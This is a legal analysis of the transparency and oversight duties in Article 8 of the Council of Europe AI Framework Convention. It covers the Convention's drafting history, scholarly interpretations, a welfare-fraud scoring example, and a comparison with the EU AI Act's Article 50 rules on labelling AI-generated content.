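# Transparency and Oversight in Article 8 of the Council of Europe AI Convention

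## The treaty and how Article 8 binds states

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS 225, "the Convention") is a Council of Europe treaty that obliges the states joining it to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 8, a single sentence on transparency and oversight, requires them to have rules that give people the information they need about AI systems, to provide for the supervision of those systems, and to address how people can recognise AI-generated content. Twenty states and the European Union have signed the Convention since September 2024. By late October 2026, only the European Union had ratified it, and it was not yet in force.

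The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 European states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, which has two bodies with similar names, the European Council and the Council of the EU. Its members include all 27 EU countries, as well as the United Kingdom, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. It drafts treaties that each state can choose to join, but it cannot legislate for its members. The best known of these treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which has its own court.

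A committee began studying in 2019 whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 members worked on the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia and Mexico, and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part. The Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September (Council of Europe, 2024).

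The negotiators chose an unusual form, the framework convention. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this choice to the first committee's feasibility study of December 2020. An ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete duties and gives rights to people or companies, while a framework convention lays down broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion over how to carry them out. The committee saw advantages in the looser form because detailed duties for AI might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

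### The words of Article 8

Article 8 requires each Party (a state or the EU, once it has ratified) to "adopt or maintain measures to ensure that adequate transparency and oversight requirements" exist. These requirements must be "tailored to the specific contexts and risks" and apply to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems". They must also cover "the identification of content generated by artificial intelligence systems".

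Article 8 requires each Party to take measures, and those measures create requirements for the ministries, hospitals or software firms that build and run AI systems. Only a Party can breach the article. A company has no obligations under it until a state has acted, and the article gives individuals no rights.

"Adopt or maintain" means that a state may comply by keeping measures it already has. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, states that new and existing measures "may be equally sufficient". The word "measures" is also broad. Article 1(2) allows "legislative, administrative or other measures", and the report's examples include statutes, technical standards, industry agreements, circulars, interpretative guidance and the internal procedures of an administration, some of which are not legally binding. General legislation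 that applies whatever the technology, such as data protection or anti-discrimination law, also counts. Suppose a state's existing data protection act makes public bodies explain automated decisions, and its interior ministry issues a circular on labelling synthetic images. The state could argue that it has done much of what Article 8 requires without passing a new law on AI.

The treaty does not define "adequate". The closest guidance is in Article 1(2), which says measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters expected each Party first to assess the risks in a given context, taking account of inequalities of power, and then to decide whether its existing rules are sufficient. A system that helps decide asylum claims needs much more than a spam filter, which may need almost nothing.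 But the treaty does not list risky uses, and the Explanatory Report leaves the Parties to balance competing interests. Article 6 confirms this discretion for the whole chapter of principles that includes Article 8, since each state implements them "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". The drafters deliberately kept the principles general so that states could apply them in rapidly changing circumstances.

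The reference to the lifecycle has the opposite effect. The drafters meant it to cover every stage of a system's life, whoever is involved, and gave eight examples: planning and design, data collection, model building, testing, supply, deployment, operation with monitoring, and retirement. A state that imposed requirements only on the users of finished products would therefore leave part of the lifecycle uncovered.

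Article 8 is also worded more firmly than several nearby articles. It requires measures to "ensure" that "adequate" transparency and oversight requirements are in place. Article 12 requires states only to take measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability, and Article 15(2) requires them to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine. A Party with no transparency requirements for AI would plainly be in breach of Article 8, but one with weak requirements could argue that they are "adequate".

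### Public authorities, private companies and the exceptions

The scope of the duty depends on who is using the AI. Article 3(1)(a) requires every Party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understood "public authority" to mean any public-law body, from a municipality to a supranational institution, and private persons who exercise official powers. A firm that runs a benefits system under contract with a ministry is therefore covered.

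For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" from AI and to declare how it will do so. A Party can either apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". The second option is still binding, but much looser. According to the Explanatory Report, it need not involve legislation and may include voluntary measures. The drafters expected states that choose it to develop their approach over time. The choice matters especially for the last phrase of Article 8, because private companies make most of the tools that generate text, images and video.

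Three declarations were on record in October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*:

| Declaring body | Date | How it will deal with private actors |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Applies the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI, which include Article 8 |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Takes "other appropriate measures", which the declaration does not specify |
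| European Union | 15 May 2026 | Applies Chapters II to VI by implementing its own AI Act |

The other eighteen signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had made no declaration. They can wait until they ratify. A state may also amend its declaration at any time afterwards, to move from the looser option to the stricter one or the reverse.

Some activities fall outside the Convention whoever carries them out. The Convention excludes matters of national defence, in wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's founding statute. The exception for national security is narrower. A Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its security interests, but these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The Convention still covers ordinary police work when national security is not at stake, and dual-use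 systems when they are used for purposes unrelated to national security.

Research and development on systems not yet made available is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters wrote that once a system is released, it should in principle comply with the Convention, including in how it was designed and developed.

A state cannot join the Convention and opt out of Article 8. Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states whose central government does not control everything the treaty covers. The Convention must still bind that central government, which has to inform its regions of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act.

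### The legal weight of the Explanatory Report

Much of this reading comes from the Explanatory Report. The drafters state at the start of the report that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, although it may help readers understand the text.

In *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, Amoroso (2025) reads the AI Convention under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs how states interpret treaties. Its Article 31 sets out the general rule that an interpreter reads the words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 also allows the use of supplementary material, such as the preparatory work, but only to confirm that reading or to settle the meaning when the general rule leaves it ambiguous or obscure,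 or leads to a manifestly unreasonable result.

Leading commentators on the Vienna Convention accept that an explanatory report can form part of a treaty's "context" under Article 31, especially when government experts wrote it and no Party objected. Experts from the negotiating governments prepared the AI Convention's Explanatory Report, and it seems to have passed without formal dissent. Amoroso nevertheless concludes that it falls under Article 32 instead, because the drafters expressly declined, in a disclaimer, to bind later interpreters. The Committee of Ministers could have made the Report part of the context by expressly endorsing it, as it did with the explanatory report to the Council of Europe's revised data protection convention in 2018.

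Amoroso discusses Article 15, on safeguards for people affected by AI decisions. The drafters wrote that such safeguards "should" include human oversight, and Amoroso interprets "should" as indicating a preferred method that states remain free to replace. The disclaimer covers the entire Report, so the same reasoning applies to Article 8. The commentary can specify what a vague word such as "adequate" means, but it cannot add a duty that the treaty's text lacks.

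### Vague or weak?

Critics of the Convention argue that its negotiators weakened its terms to win signatures outside Europe. Article 15 is again the best-documented case. Amoroso reports that the first draft, of June 2022, contained a right to human review of AI decisions that affect a person's rights, but that this right was gone by July 2023. The draft of December 2023 included a bracketed acknowledgement of the importance of human review, and the final text does not mention it. According to the press report and the commentary that Amoroso cites, states from outside the Council of Europe, above all the United States, pressed for the weaker wording, and the others agreed so that the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel would join.

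The drafts show that the text became weaker, but it is harder to establish who wanted this. The drafting group met in confidence, and Stoyanova notes that the public documents of the plenary sessions do not reveal individual states' positions. The wish to attract more states was public, however, because the first committee had listed wider participation among the advantages of a framework convention in 2020, well before the bargaining over the drafts.

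Stoyanova agrees that the negotiations lowered the level of protection, especially by regulating private actors only indirectly, but does not accept that a vaguer treaty must be weaker. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Convention does not sort systems by level of risk. Stoyanova attributes this to the treaty's higher level of abstraction and argues that abstraction need not make its obligations less robust. The argument relies on Article 1(1), which aims to make AI activities "fully consistent" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An interpreter must therefore read every principle in the treaty in the light of human rights law. For Article 8, this would mean that transparency requirements are adequate only if they are good enough to protect people's rights, even if the government concerned considers them sufficient.

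This explains the text better than the simple charge of dilution, which rests on evidence about Articles 3 and 15 more than Article 8. Stoyanova acknowledges, however, that human rights law, which is supposed to give Article 8 its content, has yet to develop precise standards for AI. The drafters also stated in the Explanatory Report that they did not intend the Convention to create new human rights obligations. Stoyanova expects the treaty and human rights law to develop together, with the treaty's principles guiding the growth of human rights standards. Until that happens, governments have a respectable legal argument for doing little.

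### Follow-up and entry into force

The Convention's follow-up body is the Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives who consult periodically and may issue recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each Party must report to the Conference on what it has done to apply the Convention to public authorities and to address the risks of AI in the private sector. The Conference decides the format of these reports. The Convention has no court of its own. If two Parties disagree about what the treaty means, Article 29 directs them to negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

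The Council of Europe describes the task of the Conference as determining how far Parties are implementing the treaty, but Article 23 only provides for the Parties to consult, exchange information and make recommendations. They have no power to rule that one of them is in breach. Closer supervision has to come from within each country, where Article 26 requires at least one independent and impartial mechanism, with adequate powers, expertise and resources, to oversee compliance. The treaty may also influence court rulings indirectly. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the 1950 convention, and Stoyanova cites the view that it will probably use this one in the same way.

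None of this has taken effect yet. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must first ratify the Convention. Once three more full months have passed, it enters into force on the first day of the following month.

The EU was the first to ratify. The European Parliament (2026) gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and the Council of Europe (2026) recorded the ratification on 15 May, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău. Albania became the twenty-first signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026 the Treaty Database still showed no ratification besides the EU's. Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe, and five are states from elsewhere: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed in its own name. Critics say the negotiators weakened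 the wording to win non-European support, but none of the five states from outside the Council of Europe has ratified so far.

Some websites have nonetheless reported that the treaty is already law. In August 2025, Werner (2024) added an update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, stating that enough states had ratified the Convention for it to enter into force on 1 November 2025, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. None of the three had ratified it, and France had not signed it. Stoyanova counted no ratifications, in a text that must date from September 2025 or later because it lists Uruguay as a signatory.

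The EU's ratification counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. On the October count, the Convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If the last of these arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Until the treaty enters into force, Article 8 does not bind anyone, even the EU, which the Council of Europe already lists as a Party.

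## Transparency and oversight as the Explanatory Report reads them

The treaty does not define "transparency" or "oversight". Paragraphs 56 to 65 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report explain what the two words cover, but they can only clarify Article 8, not add duties to it. They begin with the features that distinguish AI from ordinary software, such as complexity, opacity, adaptability and varying degrees of autonomy. A person can ask an official which rule led to a refusal, but if the refusal came from a model trained on a million old files, there may be no such rule, and even the developers may not know how the model reached its decision.

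### Who should understand what

In the Explanatory Report, the drafters recommend that the appropriate people among those who build, supply and run an AI system be able to find out how it works and how it reaches decisions. Other "relevant stakeholders" should have this information too when the circumstances call for it. How much anyone should be told depends on the type of system, the context and the person's background. For example, a hospital engineer and a patient need different information about the same diagnostic tool.

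Transparency and oversight depend heavily on records, because people cannot inspect or disclose information that was never recorded. The Explanatory Report lists data provenance (where the data came from), the validity of the sources, training methods, the data used for training and testing, efforts to reduce risk, and the decisions made in the process. With these records, people can trace how a system produces its outputs and affects rights, and can use what they find to challenge an outcome. Transparency could also mean communicating a system's purpose, its known limitations, and the assumptions and engineering choices behind it. Copyright holders might use this information to enforce their rights.

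The Explanatory Report presents most of these disclosures as optional, saying that transparency "could" require one and "may" involve another. It is firmer about people facing a consequential decision, though it still recommends rather than requires. They "should" learn what happens to their information, what kind of automation the decision-maker uses and how much, and what risks the system carries.

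### Explainability and interpretability

The Explanatory Report singles out two aspects of transparency. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable account of why a system produced a particular prediction, recommendation or decision. Interpretability is the ability to understand how the system's internal workings and logic produce its outputs.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by adding points for income and deducting points for missed payments. This method is interpretable because a loan officer can follow the whole calculation. If the bank switches to a large neural network, the officer can no longer do this, but the bank may still be able to tell a rejected applicant that missed payments counted most. The applicant then has an explanation but cannot check whether it reflects what the network did.

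The drafters consider explanations particularly important in healthcare, finance, immigration, border services and criminal justice. They suggest a modest form of explanation, a list of the factors that the system takes into account. Article 8 does not mention explainability, but Stoyanova treats it as part of the transparency principle and infers that states may have to set stricter requirements in these sensitive fields, for instance on disclosing a system's inputs and criteria. The treaty gives that reading some support, because requirements under it must be "tailored" to contexts and risks.

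*If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* warns that focusing on explanations of outputs can push aside questions about a system's inputs, its data sources and the people involved. The drafters' list of records covers many of these questions, but a state that required only lists of factors would not cover them.

Both aspects have broad limits. Explanations need only go as far as technically feasible, and the Explanatory Report acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot readily trace the precise path to a result. Disclosure may also conflict with privacy, trade secrets, national security, the rights of others, public order or judicial independence. States must strike "a proper balance" without altering the applicable human rights law, but the report does not indicate how much weight to give a software vendor's secrets against a citizen's need to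 know.

In a passage of the 2020 feasibility study that Stoyanova quotes, the first committee wrote that systems nobody can explain should at least be auditable, and that public authorities must be able to audit a system when there are sound indications that it breaks the law. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accordingly called for "transparency and auditability requirements". The *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept the phrase in January, but by July the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had dropped "auditability". Audits now appear only in the commentary, as one option among many. Stoyanova finds no changes in the wording apart from the later addition on AI-generated content, and concludes that Article 8 was uncontentious, but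 the removal of "auditability" does not quite fit that account.

### Oversight, human oversight and Article 26

Oversight in Article 8 means the various ways of monitoring, evaluating and guiding AI activities. The Explanatory Report lists authorities with legal powers, such as data protection authorities, equality bodies, consumer agencies and sectoral regulators. It also lists audits, certification, bias detection tools, technical standards, human rights impact assessments, ethical guidelines, public consultations and awareness programmes. No single item is compulsory, but because Article 8 refers to oversight "requirements", a state would struggle to justify relying on ethical advice alone.

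The list also includes protection for whistleblowers, as "one option, in some cases". The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) devoted a separate article to this protection, but the final treaty has no such article.

This general oversight differs from both a person's power over a single decision and the mechanism that each state must set up under Article 26, though the three are easily confused.

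| | What it concerns | Who carries it out | What the Convention requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight under Article 8 | AI activities at every stage, from design to retirement | Regulators, auditors and others, as each state chooses | Adequate requirements, suited to the context and risks |
| Human oversight | A particular output or decision | A person who can review, correct or stop it | Nothing explicit; the drafters recommend it in their commentary on Articles 8 and 15 |
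| Supervision under Article 26 | Compliance with the Convention's obligations | One or more independent and impartial mechanisms | A duty to establish or designate at least one |

One institution may appear in more than one row. A data protection authority that audits a police force's face-matching system provides oversight under Article 8, and the state may also designate it under Article 26. An officer who reviews and rejects a match is exercising human oversight. The audit may reveal that the system makes too many errors, but it will not stop an individual wrongful arrest.

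The negotiations also weakened Article 26. Stoyanova shows that the Zero Draft provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. Negotiators removed the reference to bans in January 2023, changed "authorities" to "mechanisms" in July, and removed the reference to supervision in December. The drafters accept that a mechanism may be part of a government body if it is functionally independent. They ask for independence from the executive and the legislature but, as Stoyanova notes, not from private companies.

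### The right to human review in the drafts

The early drafts would have set a binding rule on human oversight. In December 2021 the first committee asked for at least a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system makes or informs. Article 7 of the Zero Draft would have extended this right to any decision affecting a person's human rights, "legal rights and interests". It would also have required the authority or company to tell the person about the AI system and, where appropriate, explain the decision in plain language.

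The Revised Zero Draft of January 2023 kept the right to human review but confined it to decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms. Someone wrongly refused a parking permit by a system could have demanded a review under the first draft, but probably not under the second. Both versions allowed states to restrict the right by law.

In July the Consolidated Working Draft replaced it with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", the phrase now in Article 15. An asterisk marks the July article as a proposal by the committee's chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The article still included the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a human instead of a machine, but the December draft removed that as well.

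Amoroso records two late attempts within the Council of Europe to restore human review to the treaty. In March 2024, its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit right to human review. In April, its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, unanimously urged the Committee of Ministers to put a reference to human review back into Article 15. The ministers adopted the treaty a month later without that reference.

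Only the Explanatory Report still mentions human oversight. Its commentary on Article 8 encourages states to provide for it. Its commentary on Article 15 describes it in more detail: a person reviews the decision before or after it takes effect, the system has built-in limits that it cannot override, and the reviewer has the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Does human rights law require human oversight anyway?

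Amoroso accepts that the treaty's text does not demand human oversight but argues that human rights law obliges states to require it. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states must adopt effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to people's rights. These duties have traditionally concerned industrial and environmental hazards, and Amoroso extends them to AI systems that make or substantially inform decisions about people. Such systems make unpredictable and sometimes baffling errors. Humans make different kinds of errors because they understand what a decision means, so a human reviewer can catch mistakes that the system cannot. Amoroso thinks no technical check can currently replace that reviewer.

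Without that claim about technical checks, the argument establishes only that states must do something about the risk. Stoyanova explains that a state does not breach its duty to protect just because harm occurs. A breach also depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, whether a measure could have prevented or reduced the harm, and whether it was reasonable to expect that measure. Governments keep some discretion over how they regulate, so to establish that they must require one particular safeguard, Amoroso has to show that nothing else would be good enough.

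That is hard to show, because the claim concerns the state of the technology and weakens as AI systems get better at checking each other's work. Human reviewers are not reliable either. The drafters themselves warn in their commentary on discrimination that people may place unjustified trust in machines. Amoroso cites studies in which time pressure, deference to superiors and punishment for mistakes discouraged people from overruling an AI system.

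Amoroso responds that real oversight requires reviewers to have the power to block or reverse a decision, training in how the system fails, enough information to judge its output, and an employer that rewards scrutiny. These conditions are sensible, but they make the supposed duty more demanding and so harder to derive from general case law. Stoyanova, writing in 2025, knew of no judgment by the European Court on harm from AI. Amoroso's argument is strongest for grave decisions about individuals, such as stopping someone's income, where reading the file carefully is a small burden compared with the damage a mistake can do. It is much less convincing as a rule for every AI-assisted decision that affects rights.

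### A welfare claim flagged as fraud

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that scores every housing benefit claim by its risk of fraud. The agency sends claims above a certain score to an investigator and suspends payment in the meantime. Article 8 covers the agency once the Convention binds the state. The drafters mention welfare benefits among the uses of AI whose adverse effects could become human rights violations across society. Such harm has already occurred in the Dutch childcare allowance scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and reportedly justified decisions by saying that the algorithm had made them (Busuioc et al., 2023).

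A state that followed the Explanatory Report would make the agency keep records of where the data came from, how the developer trained and tested the system, and what the agency did to reduce errors and discrimination. The agency would tell claimants that software scores their claims, what part the score plays in a suspension, and what risks this involves. A claimant who lost payments could find out which factors were behind the score, perhaps a recent change of address or a mismatch in reported income. An equality body or data protection authority could check whether the system flags some groups more often than others without good reason. An official with authority to disagree with the score would review the file, preferably before the payments stopped.

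The state could omit much of this and still claim to comply. It could decline to publish the code or the score that triggers an investigation, citing the vendor's trade secrets or the risk that fraudsters would adapt. It could rely on the agency's internal checks instead of outside audits, and do without certification or special protection for whistleblowers. It could even omit human review of each flag if claimants had other effective safeguards under Article 15. But it could not let the agency run the system without any transparency or oversight requirements.

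Article 14, on remedies, matters if a claimant contests the suspension. It requires the state to ensure that the agency documents relevant information about the system and its use. The claimant must receive enough information to contest the decision and, "where relevant and appropriate", the use of the system itself. The claimant must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The Explanatory Report adds that the information should be clear and meaningful enough to use in the proceedings.

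The claimant could still fail on either of two thresholds. The duty to document applies only to systems with the potential to "significantly affect human rights". The loss of housing benefit may well qualify, but each state decides whether it does. The claimant is also entitled to sufficient information only if the system made the decision or "substantially informed" it, and states define that phrase too. The agency could argue that the score merely referred the file to an investigator. That argument would be weak if payment stopped automatically at a certain score, but much stronger if nothing happened until the investigator had finished.

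Stoyanova objects that such thresholds divide human rights harms into ordinary and significant ones, whereas human rights law requires a remedy for both. She also finds no clear duty in Article 14 to tell people that an authority has used an AI system. The drafters concede that affected people may never find out, and people who don't know about the score cannot challenge it. A state can address this under Article 8 by requiring the agency to notify everyone it scores.

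### What national administrative law has to supply

Because the treaty leaves so much open, *Transparency in Algorithmic Governance* (Muzi, 2025) looks for the detail in national administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions. Muzi describes the Convention's idea of transparency as broad and rights-based, and the AI Act's as mainly technical and market-driven. Administrative law can put both into practice through access to information, the duty to give reasons, participation and review. For the benefit claimant, this could mean seeing the file, receiving written reasons, answering the suspicion before payment stops and appealing to a court.

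This approach has the practical advantage of putting the burden on the agency. An agency that cannot say why it stopped a payment has failed to give reasons, even if an opaque model is the cause. Courts can also act before the law on AI is complete. Stoyanova cites the Dutch case on SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, as one of the national rulings that have moved ahead of the European Court.

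The protection varies by country, however. Della Cananea (2026) compares legal systems inside and outside the EU and finds a common core of safeguards, including due process, transparency and human supervision, but also significant differences, especially where intellectual property and "black box" systems limit access to information. Some states are adding rules specific to AI. Ferrari Zumbini (2026) cites Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which requires public authorities to ensure that their AI systems operate transparently and that their use is traceable.

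Administrative law also gives people little help against private companies. If a bank's system rejects an applicant, the applicant has no public file to inspect and must rely on data protection law, consumer law, and the approach the state has chosen for private actors under Article 3.

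## Identifying AI-generated content under Article 8 and the EU AI Act

The last words of Article 8, on "the identification of content generated by artificial intelligence systems", were added late in the drafting. The Council of Europe's working draft of July 2023 defined AI partly by its ability to generate "text, sound, image or other content", but its article on transparency and oversight did not address how people would recognise such content. The draft of 18 December 2023 included a separate paragraph that would have required each Party to take measures "to enable detection and transparency" of AI-generated content, "in view of Article 5", which protects democratic institutions and processes. The whole paragraph was in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not yet agreed.

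The timing suggests that the G7's Hiroshima principles for developers of advanced AI were one influence. The G7 governments adopted them on 30 October 2023, between the two drafts, and they encourage watermarking and other ways for users to identify AI-generated content. The Explanatory Report lists these principles among the documents that the negotiators took into account. Letrône and Hayashi (2025), in *Current Developments on Labelling of AI-Generated Content*, find similar recommendations from the UN, the OECD and UNESCO, and describe a general consensus that people should be able to learn where content comes from.

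The final text drops the brackets, the separate paragraph, the word "detection" and the reference to Article 5. It makes "identification" one of the matters that a state's transparency and oversight requirements must cover. In some ways this is stronger than the December draft. Without the reference to Article 5, the clause extends beyond elections and public debate to uses such as voice cloning for fraud. A state must also ensure that adequate requirements exist, whereas the draft called only for measures to enable detection. But the final wording is even less specific about the means. "Detection" implied that someone examining a file should be able to find out how it was made, while a simple caption may be enough for "identification".

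The clause may also have a gap, because it covers content that AI has "generated" and does not mention real footage altered with AI. The Council of Europe's commentary on Article 5 lists the two separately, as "AI-generated content" and "AI-enabled manipulation of authentic content". A government could therefore argue that the clause does not cover a recording of a genuine speech in which AI has replaced a few words. That argument is weak, because AI generated the replacement words and because the clause is only an example of what transparency requirements must include. The AI Act covers both generated and manipulated content.

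### Paragraph 59 of the Explanatory Report

Paragraph 59 explains that the clause is meant to prevent deception and to help people tell "authentic, human-generated content" from AI-generated content as this becomes harder. It gives labelling and watermarking as examples of suitable techniques. A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption. A watermark is a signature embedded in the content, which usually only software can read.

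The phrase "authentic, human-generated" conflates authenticity with human origin. People forged photographs long before generative AI existed, and an AI-generated diagram may be accurate. Identifying content as AI-generated lets an audience know how it was made, which is often useful, but not whether it is true. Letrône and Hayashi see this as a practical advantage, because requiring labels on AI-generated images is simpler than requiring social media companies to remove disinformation. To remove it, companies must decide what is false, and they may remove too much.

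The drafters made these techniques subject to four conditions: their availability, their "proven effectiveness", the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the particular features of each type of content. A state may therefore treat photographs and plain text differently. A government reluctant to require watermarks could most easily rely on the condition of proven effectiveness, by arguing that nobody has shown they work well enough. However, the conditions apply to the techniques and not to the clause itself, so a government that rejects watermarks still needs some other requirement. It could make advertisers disclose their use of AI, which takes no special technology.

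### The duties in Article 50

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes its duties directly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. A company that sells a video generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a commercial with it is a deployer. Article 50 applies regardless of the system's risk category under the Act, so it also covers a harmless image generator.

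Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context to a reasonably attentive person. Systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime are exempt, unless the public can use them to report crimes.

The Convention's counterpart is Article 15(2), which requires each Party to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people interacting with an AI system are told they are doing so. The July 2023 draft was firmer and gave "any person" a right to know. The exceptions in the commentary are close to those in the AI Act. No notice is necessary where the use of AI is obvious, or where notice would defeat the purpose of a law enforcement operation. The drafters expected chatbots on government websites to require notice. A state could satisfy Article 15(2) by copying Article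 50(1) of the AI Act into its own law, but it could also comply by making a reasonable effort, even if that effort failed.

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing, such as correcting spelling, or does not substantially change the user's input. Uses authorised by law to fight crime are also exempt.

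The AI Act requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Some of this wording closely resembles paragraph 59, and the negotiators of the Convention took the AI Act into account. However, technical limits in the AI Act affect only how good the marking has to be, and a provider must still mark its output, whereas a state can cite the same limits under the Convention as a reason not to require marking at all.

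Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform anyone exposed to an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system. The first infers feelings from signals such as a face or voice, and the second sorts people into groups by their physical or behavioural characteristics. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are again exempt, subject to safeguards. The Convention has no specific rule for these systems, so the general transparency duty in Article 8 would have to cover them.

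Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose two kinds of content:

- **Deepfakes.** These are AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.
- **Text on matters of public interest.** The duty applies to AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform the public. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

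Both duties exempt uses that the law authorises to fight crime. The exception for reviewed text is much wider in practice. A newspaper can publish an article drafted entirely by AI without a label, provided an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. This is defensible because readers have someone to hold to account, but it means they cannot assume that a human wrote an unlabelled article.

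Under Article 50(5), people must receive the required information clearly and no later than when they first encounter the system or content. Letrône and Hayashi doubt whether an invisible, machine-readable mark can meet this requirement and suggest that providers may also need to inform people in a form they can perceive. If the mark alone is enough, many viewers will depend on a platform or detection tool to read it.

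### Dates, fines and guidelines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, gave providers of systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty in Article 50(2), as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. That extension has now expired, and it did not cover the other duties in Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

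The European Commission has also issued guidelines on who must do what under Article 50. It approved their content on 20 July 2026 but deferred formal adoption until all the translations were ready (European Commission (2026)). The Commission's website, last updated on 5 November, offers the guidelines in 23 languages and lists them as adopted, but gives no separate date for formal adoption. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that they are not binding but are intended to shape enforcement by the national market surveillance authorities.

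### The Code of Practice

Article 50 does not specify how to mark a file or what a label should look like. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, provides much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it with the help of the Commission's AI Office. Under its first section, providers should combine several layers of machine-readable marking, including digitally signed metadata (information attached to a file about its origin) (Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026)). Its second section covers how deployers label deepfakes and text on matters of public interest. The EU has created icons that deployers may use.

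Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 apply either way. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. Companies that choose another method must show that it is adequate, and the Commission warns that different national authorities will assess them individually. This gives companies that sell across the EU a strong reason to sign.

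By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that had signed both. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers. The deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. The provider figure overstates the number of companies making generative AI because firms that sell marking and detection tools may also sign that section.

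Some of the largest signatories have reservations. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Meta warned against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people" and adding regulatory complexity for providers. Google also expressed concern about added complexity when it signed. Companies have an interest in lighter rules, but the worry about too many labels is reasonable, and a common set of icons partly addresses it.

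### How far apart are the two texts?

| | Article 8 of the Convention | Article 50 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Parties, once the Convention is in force | Providers and deployers, public and private |
| What they must do | Ensure adequate transparency and oversight requirements, including on identifying AI-generated content | Inform people who deal with an AI; mark output; give notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; disclose deepfakes and certain text |
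| Main exceptions | None in Article 8; the Convention excludes national defence, and largely excludes national security and research before release | Obvious cases, standard editing, authorised uses against crime, text under editorial responsibility; lighter disclosure for art and satire |
| Enforcement | An independent mechanism in each country; reports to the other Parties | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

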